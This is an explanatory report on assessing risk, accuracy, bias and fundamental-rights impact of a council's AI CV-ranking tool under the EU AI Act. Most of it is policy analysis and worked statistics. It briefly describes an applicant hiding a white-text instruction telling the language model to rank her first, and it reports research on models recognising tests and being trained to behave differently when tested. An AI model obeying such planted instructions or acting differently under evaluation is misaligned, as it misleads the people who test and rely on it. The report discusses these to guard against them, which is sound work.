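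Harm to rights is difficult to assess because it has no common unit. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission stated that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money, as Gasiola and colleagues note. Courts do sometimes award money for such harm. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum compensated one person for one breach, and it would be a poor basis for weighing discriminatory rejections against physical injuries.

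Harm can also fall mainly on a small group. Suppose 400 of the council's 20,000 applicants have a long career gap, and they account for 60 of the 100 wrongful rejections. The tool would wrongly reject 15% of them and only 0.2% of everyone else, but a matrix that used the overall rate of 0.5% would not show this difference.

Courts also ask whether an interference with a right serves a legitimate aim and whether it is necessary and proportionate, so a low risk score does not settle whether the interference is justified. If the CV tool guessed applicants' personalities from their writing style, a court might find this unnecessary, even if it rarely changed the result, because recruiters could draw up an equally good shortlist without the guesses.

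The usual formula for combining likelihood and severity has problems of its own. Expected risk is the sum, over every possible harmful event *E*, of its probability multiplied by its severity:

Expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

With this formula, a devastating but very rare harm can get the same score as a frequent nuisance. Many organisations also use severity ranks from 1 to 5 in the calculation, although a harm ranked 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as one ranked 2.

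Scoring is still worth doing. A company with 60 hazards and two engineers has to decide what to fix first, and without a written scale it may choose whatever is cheapest. Scores also make it easier to compare one version of a product with the next. Courts already grade harm to rights when they assess how serious an interference is to decide whether it is proportionate.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead of giving them prices. In this "severity-first" approach, the assessor decides how serious a harm would be before considering its likelihood. They argue that the Act already works this way, because it bans some practices outright and selects high-risk uses mainly for the severity of their effects. Under this approach, the company would class discriminatory rejection as serious from the start, so it could not drop the hazard merely by choosing a unit that made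 it look rare.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how the audit firm Eticas turns a measurement into a score. Its example uses published tests of how often an older model, GPT-4-0314, revealed an email address from earlier in its input. The model never did so when testers gave it no example of such a disclosure, but it did so 51% of the time after one example and 84% after three. On the firm's scale of 0 to 5, these results scored 1, 4 and 5. Eticas gave the model the worst of the three scores because an average would have hidden how easily the model's protection failed.

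Calculating the scores is simple, but setting the thresholds takes judgement. The top severity score starts at a rate of 60% for this type of leak, but at 30% when a model reproduces personal data from its training, because the user doesn't know the data is there. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe these thresholds as a first attempt. They keep most of their other thresholds private, which makes those harder to challenge. A provider that wants a regulator to trust its scores should include its thresholds, and the reasons for them, in its risk management file.

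### Human oversight as a safeguard

Human oversight is probably the most tempting control for a company like this one, because Article 14 already requires it, it does not involve altering another firm's language model, and on paper it reduces almost any risk. But the evidence does not justify assuming that recruiters will correct 80% of wrongful rejections, which would reduce the number of people harmed each year from 100 to 20.

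The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested human oversight in 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game that involved repaying money. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would do well.

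Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen had performed well. There were three groups:

- 460 people decided without AI.
- 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system, which did not use gender or nationality.
- 477 saw recommendations from a discriminatory system, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told people in the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but they were just as likely to follow its advice as those with the fair system. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared among those using the fair system and became a bias against women among those using the discriminatory one, so oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

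Gaudeul and colleagues found that these professionals often overrode the system's advice, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The fair system also did not remove bias over nationality. A recommendation can therefore disadvantage a group even if people frequently ignore it.

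The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These professionals put their employer's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough. It recommends monitoring the results of decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

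The size of these effects may not carry over to real recruitment, because choosing between two short profiles for a few euros is very different from hiring a colleague. But the experiment made oversight easier in one respect than it would be at the council, because participants saw both applicants side by side. A recruiter who reads only the top 30 CVs never sees the woman in 140th place, so they cannot correct the tool's mistake about her.

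A University of Washington experiment supports the same conclusion, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions. One intervention reduced the bias by 13%, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the bias.

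*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It scores gender fairness in recruiting, with higher scores meaning fairer outcomes. The AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. When recruiters reviewed them, the score rose to 0.791, still below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched manually without recommendations. Manual searches that recruiters made after looking at the recommendations scored highest.

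These results are compatible with the Joint Research Centre's. Recruiters who review a biased list can reduce its bias without fully removing it, and they seem to do better when they also look beyond the list. The company should therefore test the tool with recruiters and count how many errors they correct, instead of subtracting an assumed number from its estimate.

The company could also add some randomly chosen CVs from below the cut-off to those that recruiters read, without showing their rank. If recruiters shortlisted five out of 1,000 such applicants, the company could roughly estimate that the tool wrongly rejects 0.5% of the people below the cut-off. The estimate would reflect the recruiters' own biases, and the council would have to agree to the extra reading. But the extra reading would give some overlooked applicants a second chance, and give the company evidence about the hazard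 that its records are least likely to reveal.

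## Testing accuracy, bias and robustness before release

The company needs test results to judge whether its CV tool's risks are acceptable. Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The article does not specify a metric or a minimum score.

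In the Act, "accuracy" means how well a system performs the task its provider built it for, which is broader than the statistical meaning, the share of answers that are right. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides the assessment into four choices: which metrics to use, how to weigh them against each other, what data to test on and what score is good enough. When the paper appeared in April 2026, no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling explained what level of accuracy was appropriate.

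### Turning the law into checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn the Act's wording into steps an engineer could follow. It groups the duties for high-risk systems under 11 requirements, divides those into 48 narrower ones, and matches them with 66 checks drawn from standards, audit manuals and research. Only 13 of the checks are tests, which examine how the system or its data performs, while the other 53 are controls, which examine procedures and documents.

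The list would help the company plan its work. Its robustness checks include stress testing, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But like the draft risk management standard, the list has no pass mark, so users must set their own. For algorithmic fairness, it calls for verifying that the provider applied fairness metrics across protected groups, but doesn't specify which metrics to use or what results are acceptable. Read literally, this check could be passed by calculating a metric, even if the score was terrible.

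The main check for accuracy is calibration, meaning that the system's confidence matches its results. If the CV tool gives 100 applicants an 80% chance of being suitable, about 80 of them should be. But a calibrated tool can still be useless. If 10% of applicants are suitable and the tool gives everyone a 10% chance, its scores are correct on average but give no way to rank the applicants.

Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the list with a system at the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on vehicles. For that system, checking the data for bias meant balancing different types of attack. This makes sense for vehicle security, but it gives a recruitment company little help with discrimination. The researchers intend each sector to add its own metrics and procedures.

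### Choosing a metric, test data and a pass mark

The choice of metric can determine which version of a product looks better. Suppose the company tests two versions of its tool on 1,000 CVs, and a panel of recruiters has judged 100 of the applicants suitable.

| | Shortlisted | Suitable among them | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60 | 50 | 94% | 83% | 50% |
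| Version B | 150 | 90 | 93% | 60% | 90% |
| Rejecting everyone | 0 | 0 | 90% | – | 0% |

Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool shortlists. Version A has the higher accuracy but misses half of the suitable applicants. A program that rejected everyone would be 90% accurate, because 90% of applicants are unsuitable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could be about as accurate across the whole population.

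The company could combine precision and recall into a single number, the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The company picks β, and a higher value gives recall more weight. Version B scores 0.72 to version A's 0.63 when β is 1, but A scores 0.74 to B's 0.64 when β is 0.5. If the company chose 0.5, a council that saw only the final score could not tell that the company had put recruiters' time ahead of applicants' chances. Reporting precision and recall separately is better, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also favour this for transparency, but the company then needs a pass mark for each. Annex IV of the Act requires the provider to justify its metrics in the technical file and to give accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used.

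These figures depend on who decided that an applicant was suitable. If the company treats past shortlists as the correct answers, the figures measure how closely the tool matches past recruiters' decisions, including any prejudice in them. A new panel that reads the CVs without names would judge suitability better, but it would be expensive.

The test CVs must also resemble the ones the tool will receive. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must reflect the geographical and other settings in which the provider intends the system to operate. Testing on CVs from applicants for bank jobs would reveal little about how the tool ranks social workers. Test data may matter more to this company than to most. Article 10(6) applies the Act's data-quality rules only to test data when a system is developed without training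 a model. The company could argue that its tool falls under this provision if it only writes instructions for a language model that it never trains.

Even a representative sample can be too small to compare important subgroups. If the company sorts its 1,000 CVs by two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups, it gets 40 combinations with an average of 25 CVs each, of which two or three are from suitable applicants. That is too few for the company to learn much about how the tool treats, for example, older Black women. Developers often only match the proportions of each characteristic separately, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this can hide poor performance for people with particular combinations of characteristics.

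Setting the pass mark partly means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the provider has to do anyway. The provider could base it on how well human recruiters do, but would have to choose between matching the average recruiter and matching the best one. The pass mark also depends on how the council uses the list. If recruiters read every CV and use the ranking only to decide the order, moderate recall might be enough. If they read only the first 30, the tool in effect rejects everyone else, so the pass mark should be much higher.

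Finally, when the company sets its thresholds before testing, it should specify whether the estimate or the lower limit of its confidence interval has to meet them. Version B's recall of 90%, for example, comes from 100 suitable applicants, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%. With a pass mark of 85%, the tool would pass on the estimate but fail on the lower limit.

### The impact ratio and its uncertainty

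Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect and reduce them. It does not prescribe a calculation. The most familiar one comes from the United States and compares selection rates. Suppose the tool shortlists 60 of 200 men and 11 of 50 women:

Impact ratio = (11/50) / (60/200) = 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73

Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a starting point for investigators. The regulation that sets it, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), also allows them to find adverse impact at higher ratios. The tool in the example fails the rule, but it would have passed if it had shortlisted one more woman, because the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

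A result that turns on one person calls for a confidence interval. A ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so statisticians work with its natural logarithm, which behaves more symmetrically. If *a* of *m* women and *b* of *n* men are on the shortlist, the standard error of the log ratio (the typical size of its random error) is approximately:

SE = √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*) = √(1/11 − 1/50 + 1/60 − 1/200) = 0.287

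The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the log ratio, ln 0.733 = −0.310, so it runs from −0.873 to 0.253. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio between 0.42 and 1.29. The tool might be less than half as likely to shortlist a woman as a man, or 29% more likely, so the test cannot distinguish serious discrimination from none.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of women. Even with unlimited male applicants, the interval would run from about 0.44 to 1.24. With ten times as many men and women and the same selection rates, it would narrow to between 0.61 and 0.88. The company would then know that the tool disadvantaged women, but not whether the true ratio was below 0.8. To show that it was, the company would need about 42 times the original numbers, or some 8,400 men and 2,100 women.

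A vendor could truthfully describe the original result as "no statistically significant difference", and a busy council might take this to mean that the tool is fair. The council should therefore ask for the confidence interval. A small sample is also harder to excuse before release than afterwards, because it is easy to run another few thousand CVs through the software, although finding enough real CVs from the smaller groups is difficult.

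Very large tests have the opposite problem. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) points out that even minor differences become statistically significant once a sample reaches the thousands. If a tool shortlisted 30% of 10,000 men and 28.5% of 10,000 women, the difference would be significant, although the ratio of the two rates would be 0.95. A provider should therefore report both the ratio, which shows how large the difference is, and its interval, which shows how uncertain that estimate is.

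### Why fairness measures conflict

Equal selection rates are only one idea of fairness. An employer might care more that a place on the shortlist means the same thing for every group, and a suitable applicant might care more about her chance of reaching it. Usually a tool cannot satisfy every such measure at once. The reason is arithmetical, and four quantities are enough to show it:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who are suitable.
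- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the group's shortlisted applicants who are suitable. It is another name for precision.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool leaves out.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it shortlists.

In a group of *N* people, the tool shortlists *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) suitable applicants. For each of these it also shortlists (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. Dividing the number of unsuitable people on the shortlist by all the unsuitable people in the group, *N* × (1 − *p*), gives:

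FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never shortlists an unsuitable person. The table gives an example with 100 applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants (*p*) | 50 (0.50) | 25 (0.25) |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 40 | 20 |
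| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 10 | 5 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 10/50 = 0.20 | 5/75 = 0.07 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is three times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The impact ratio is 0.50, below the four-fifths threshold, even though the tool finds suitable people equally well in both groups. The company could equalise the selection rates by shortlisting 50 people from group B, but at most 25 of them could be suitable, so the group's PPV would fall to 0.5 or lower. If the company instead cut group A's shortlist to 25, it would leave out at least half of that group's suitable applicants.

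Lawmakers don't have to demand every fairness measure at once and can choose the one that fits the harm in each context. This is the best reply to the objection that fairness testing is arbitrary because a vendor can always find a measure that its product passes and a critic can find one that it fails. When software looks for welfare fraud, a false positive puts an innocent family under investigation, so the false positive rate deserves most attention. In recruitment, a false negative may deny a suitable person a job, which is worse than the unnecessary interview that results from a false positive. That favours comparing how often the tool finds suitable people in each group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does this with a measure called the equal opportunity difference. US regulators chose to start from selection rates.

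This reply deals with the mathematics, but the AI Act does not specify which measure to use in recruitment or any other area, so each provider chooses for itself. Also, if group B's base rate of 0.25 comes from past recruiters who underrated its members, equal false negative rates would carry that prejudice forward while appearing fair. Selection rates do not depend on anyone's judgement of who was suitable. For the CV tool, the company could reasonably report both measures and treat a low impact ratio as something it has to explain.

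### The data needed to test for bias

To compare ethnic groups, the company has to know applicants' ethnicity, which most CVs do not state. The GDPR protects special categories of data most strictly, and these include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Testing for bias against women is therefore legally easier than testing for bias against disabled people.

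The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The company can already rely on it, well before the high-risk duties start. Orrick notes that the extension does not require anyone to look for bias, so the council may test the tool on its own applicants but does not have to under this article.

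The text in the Official Journal of the European Union attaches conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits re-use, applies pseudonyms and strong security, and controls who has access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
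- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's two data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for the extension to remain clearly limited and strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. Their caution is understandable, because a file that lists applicants' ethnicity and disabilities could leak or be used to discriminate. But an organisation that holds no such data cannot find out whether its tool discriminates in practice.

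The condition about other data will probably cause arguments. Comparing simulated applicants who differ only in name needs no sensitive data, but it would show only whether the model responds to names. To find out whether the tool penalises something that is more common in one group, such as a foreign degree or an address in a particular district, the company needs data on real applicants and their real characteristics.

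The ban on sharing also creates a practical obstacle, because the council may hold ethnicity data from its equality monitoring forms while the company has the tool and the expertise. Read literally, the article would prevent the council from sending the company those records. Since the amendment, however, the council could calculate the selection rates itself and pass on only the totals. These totals will be misleading if applicants who decline to state their ethnicity differ from those who answer.

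### What robustness means

"Robustness" is vaguer than accuracy. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that testing for it requires specifying which aspect of performance should stay stable and what disturbance the system should withstand.

Two groups of researchers tested systems that use the same type of neural network to find disease in medical images. One group altered images of tissue samples to fool a model that detects kidney cancer, using six kinds of attack at three strengths. The other trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both groups measured how far performance fell. A good result on one test would be almost no evidence of a good result on the other, because resistance to tampering does not help a model perform well on a different population of patients.

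For the CV tool, the same applicants should probably stay in the top 30, if that is how far recruiters read. A drop in score from 72 to 70 makes no difference to someone in 400th place, but it could push someone in 29th out of the top 30. The disturbances might include a new page layout, spelling mistakes, a translated job title or a CV that the applicant rewrote with a chatbot. Article 15 also covers deliberate manipulation, such as an applicant hiding an instruction in white text that tells the language model to rank her first.

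Engineers can test for most of these with pairs of CVs too. Deciding which differences should not matter is harder. A tool that gave every applicant the same score would be robust but useless, so the company also has to check that the ranking changes when an applicant adds a relevant qualification.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that define shared terms, and more detailed standards for each field that list the likely disturbances and suitable tests. Writing more standards would take time, and the existing programme is already late. But a common list for recruitment would stop each vendor from choosing the disturbances its own product handles best.

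### Performance in use

In an unusually well-documented case from recruitment, a vendor's models looked fairer in development than in use. The company, pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. It aimed to remove bias from each model before release. Outside researchers whom it funded inspected seven models and confirmed that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Its own researchers later found no worrying differences in selection rates across all applications.

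*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the hiring models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the study's threshold for adverse impact, which required a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

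Pooling results across jobs can hide bias in each one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool shortlists 40 men and 20 women for a payroll job, and 20 men and 40 women for a library job. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the combined ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. Bommasani and colleagues point out that official guidance on New York City's bias-audit law appears to let vendors merge data from several employers in this way.

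The company selling the CV tool therefore faces a trade-off between results for single vacancies, which may rest on a handful of people, and pooled results, which can hide opposite biases. Bommasani and colleagues handled this by leaving out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, and by correcting for the false alarms that arise when researchers test hundreds of positions. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%. Around 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the researchers expect their results to understate the problem.

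The case is limited evidence of a gap between development and use, because the researchers did not test the same models before and after release. They also had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not check the models' accuracy. They did not establish why the disparities arose, but one plausible reason is that pymetrics trained each model to distinguish an employer's current staff from random people in its database. Applicants for a particular job may not resemble either group, so a model that treated racial groups equally in training could treat them unequally in use. A provider can reduce this risk by testing on past applicants for the same kind of post and repeating the test with the first few hundred applicants after release.

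### Language models and changing results

Replacing the language model behind a hiring tool can reverse the direction of a bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave 14 language models matched applications to screen. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. The newer models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. They also either favoured women or showed no gender gap.

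Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence of a general trend. It is much stronger evidence that the results of a bias test apply only to the model tested. If the company had corrected its tool for GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for men and then switched to a newer model, the correction could have increased a bias in favour of women. The company should repeat the whole test whenever its supplier changes the model.

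The wording of the instructions needs testing as well. A company might tell the model not to discriminate and find that this works on short, artificial prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a more demanding design, which tries each of four anti-bias instructions both in a simple prompt and in one with realistic details about the hiring situation. The instructions range from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The company could copy this design using the council's actual job descriptions. The paper's charts average the results over the four instructions, but the company needs the result for the one instruction in its product.

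Small tests of language models can also produce warning signs that are hard to interpret. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports an impact ratio below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons. In that hiring test, a Claude Sonnet model selected 50% of profiles with names typical of white men and 65% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.77. The test used only 24 invented profiles. The paper treats the result as a reason to investigate further and does not conclude that any product on the market discriminates.

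A newer concern is test awareness, where a language model can pick up signs that a prompt comes from a test and might then respond differently. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. It could tell test prompts from real ones in all six, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that their answers change.

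The evidence is mixed on whether models answer differently when they recognise a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are in a test. Hua and colleagues, however, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to have recognised the evaluation.

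None of this research measured whether a CV-ranking tool behaves more fairly when it is being tested, and it is too early to assume that it does. But pairs of identical CVs with only the name changed are highly artificial test material. The company can guard against this possibility with little extra work by mixing the altered CVs into batches of real ones, running them through the same software that the council will use, and comparing the results with those from its ordinary tests.

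## Assessing effects on fundamental rights before use

The company can test its CV tool thoroughly and still miss harm that depends on the council's practices, such as how many CVs its recruiters read and how it handles complaints from rejected applicants. Article 27 of the AI Act therefore requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment covers the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, non-discrimination, the right to engage in work and the right to an effective remedy.

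### What Article 27 requires

The duty falls mainly on public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that use credit scoring. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, it covers only systems that are high-risk because of their use, except those in critical infrastructure. A public hospital would have to assess software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, but not a scanner that is high-risk only as a medical device.

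The council makes the assessment once, before first use. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, it may in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has made. It must update the information if it considers that any part has changed, for example because it has started using the tool to recruit social workers. The council judges this itself, so if it never checks how its recruiters use the ranking, it may never find a reason to update the information.

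The council then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on an official form. The authority does not have to approve them, and Article 27 sets no waiting period or minimum standard for the results. A council could report that its tool would probably disadvantage disabled applicants and start using it the next day without breaching this article. It might well breach equality law, however. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, describes the duty as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form.

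### The Commission's draft template

The Commission released a draft of the form on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, wrote the draft with contributions from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The form's questions for deployers follow the parts of Article 27(1). A draft explanatory notice covers who must make the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties.

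The Commission also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool.

The table goes through the six parts of Article 27(1) for the council, with the error rates from the earlier examples.

| Part | The council's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) Process | The tool ranks everyone who applies for a vacancy. Two recruiters read the first 30 CVs and choose whom to interview. |
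| (b) Period and frequency | Two years from January 2028, with about 200 vacancies and 20,000 applications a year. |
| (c) People affected | All applicants, particularly people with long career gaps, disabled people, older people and people with foreign qualifications. |
| (d) Specific risks of harm | The tool may rank suitable people so low that nobody reads their CVs. The provider estimates 100 cases a year, 60 of them among the 400 applicants with long career gaps. |
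| (e) Human oversight | Recruiters can depart from the ranking. For each vacancy they also read five randomly chosen CVs from below the cut-off. |
| (f) Response if harm occurs | The head of recruitment can suspend the tool. A rejected applicant can ask a named officer to have someone read their CV. |

These answers are specific enough for an authority to challenge. The council could instead have written under (e) that "recruiters take all final decisions". That would be true, but it would hide that nobody reads most of the CVs for a typical vacancy with 100 applicants.

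Part (f) covers what the council will do after something goes wrong. Article 27 does not expressly require the council to prevent the harm, although FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats preventive measures as an essential part of the assessment.

The six parts also don't cover whether the council needs the tool at all. FRA recommends ending every assessment by asking whether the interference with people's rights is necessary and proportionate to the benefits, given the alternatives that do not use AI. For the council, the obvious alternative is to read every CV. With 35 CVs read for each vacancy, 13,000 a year go unread. Reading them at three minutes each would take 650 hours, well under half of one full-time job. Saving that time looks like a small benefit compared with 100 people wrongly rejected each year. The council would need other evidence in the tool's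 favour, for instance that it finds suitable people whom recruiters tend to overlook.

### What the Fundamental Rights Agency found

FRA's report is also one of the few field studies of how organisations handle these questions. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers held 38 interviews about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with people whose organisations were both, and twelve with experts, such as academics and people who had worked on the systems.

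| Area | Interviews | Example of a system | A right that nobody mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Judging an applicant's origin from speech | Liberty |
| Education | 6 | Assessing young children's reading | Education |
| Employment | 7 | Ranking job applicants | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work |
| Law enforcement | 6 | Flagging complaints to the police that may be false | Presumption of innocence |
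| Public benefits | 9 | Supporting decisions on social insurance claims | Social security and social assistance |

None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks. Some had informal routines. One recruitment provider, for example, held quarterly meetings to discuss the assumptions behind its test data. An employment deployer measured bias by sex and age, which raised awareness but led to no new processes or policies. Another provider said it had not developed internal guidelines because its customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights.

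The last column has striking gaps, but some people who did not name a right still noticed the harm. Several people in education recognised that a system could misjudge a child's reading, and one benefits provider mentioned lost income. However, a provider of dialect-detection software for asylum cases saw no risk to the right to asylum, at least at first. An expert pointed out that if the software failed to recognise a dialect, the authorities would presume that the applicant was lying.

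Prompting helped in some cases. When interviewers raised children's rights, a deployer in education agreed they were worth examining, and someone in public benefits accepted that other rights could be at stake but did not know enough to assess them. If the template only has a field for "specific risks of harm", deployers will probably write about privacy and bias, because those are the risks they already have in mind. FRA wants guidance that always covers privacy, equality and access to a remedy, and gives examples of other rights for each area. Its own list for a CV-ranking tool includes freedom of religion and the rights of older people.

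The interviewees also disagreed about classification, and some used criteria that are not in the Act. One thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because existing safeguards had ruled out any danger.

They relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. FRA found it mostly unclear why they had chosen particular safeguards or whether anyone had checked that these worked. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory system about as readily as a fair one, which suggests that the council should not assume human oversight will reduce risks.

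People working in employment seemed to have the most experience of dealing with bias. One deployer replaced home addresses, which can indicate social class, with the distance to the workplace. An expert described a useful check, which is to remove the obvious clues to applicants' sex and then try to predict it from the remaining data. If the prediction works, the data still contain proxies, which are apparently neutral facts that reveal a protected characteristic.

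FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public in the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, six each about education, employment and law enforcement. The six jobseekers generally saw some value in recruitment software, but most worried that it would reinforce existing biases. They wanted to know what part the software played and wanted people to stay involved. Opinion was less favourable in an EU survey of about 26,400 people, in which 57% had a negative view of using digital technologies such as AI to select job applicants and 36% had a positive view.

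These interviews are too few to show how common any practice is, as FRA acknowledges. FRA also had trouble finding people willing to talk, and those who agreed may have been more confident about their systems than those who refused. FRA promised interviewees anonymity, so outsiders cannot check their descriptions against the systems.

The timing of the interviews matters most for interpreting the results. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, and there was no official template or guidance on classification. FRA therefore could not have found compliance with Article 27, and its results are better read as a baseline for later practice. The results also do not cover the changes of 2026, because FRA (2025) completed the work before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus.

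But the missing template is only part of the explanation. The Netherlands already had a fundamental rights assessment for algorithms, and a pilot there found that some participating government bodies lacked the expertise to carry it out. The council may also lack that expertise when it has the final template.

### Canada's scored alternative

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to score the impact of automated decision systems. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions give a raw impact score of up to 169 points, including up to 55 for the data the system uses and up to 52 for its effects. Another 41 questions, about consultation and safeguards, give a mitigation score of up to 77. The final score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I (little impact) to Level IV (very high impact), and the level determines which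 safeguards the department must apply.

Mitigation counts only if it reaches 80% of the maximum, which means at least 62 points. The department then deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Suppose a ranking tool like the council's has a raw score of 90:

| Mitigation score | Share of maximum | Final score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 90 | 53% | III |
| 61 | 79% | 90 | 53% | III |
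| 62 | 81% | 90 × 0.85 = 76.5 | 45% | II |

The last column assumes that each level covers a quarter of the range, as in earlier versions of the tool.

A department with 61 points has a strong incentive to earn one more, but a department with 20 would get no deduction even if it tripled its score. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could earn the deduction without consulting anyone.

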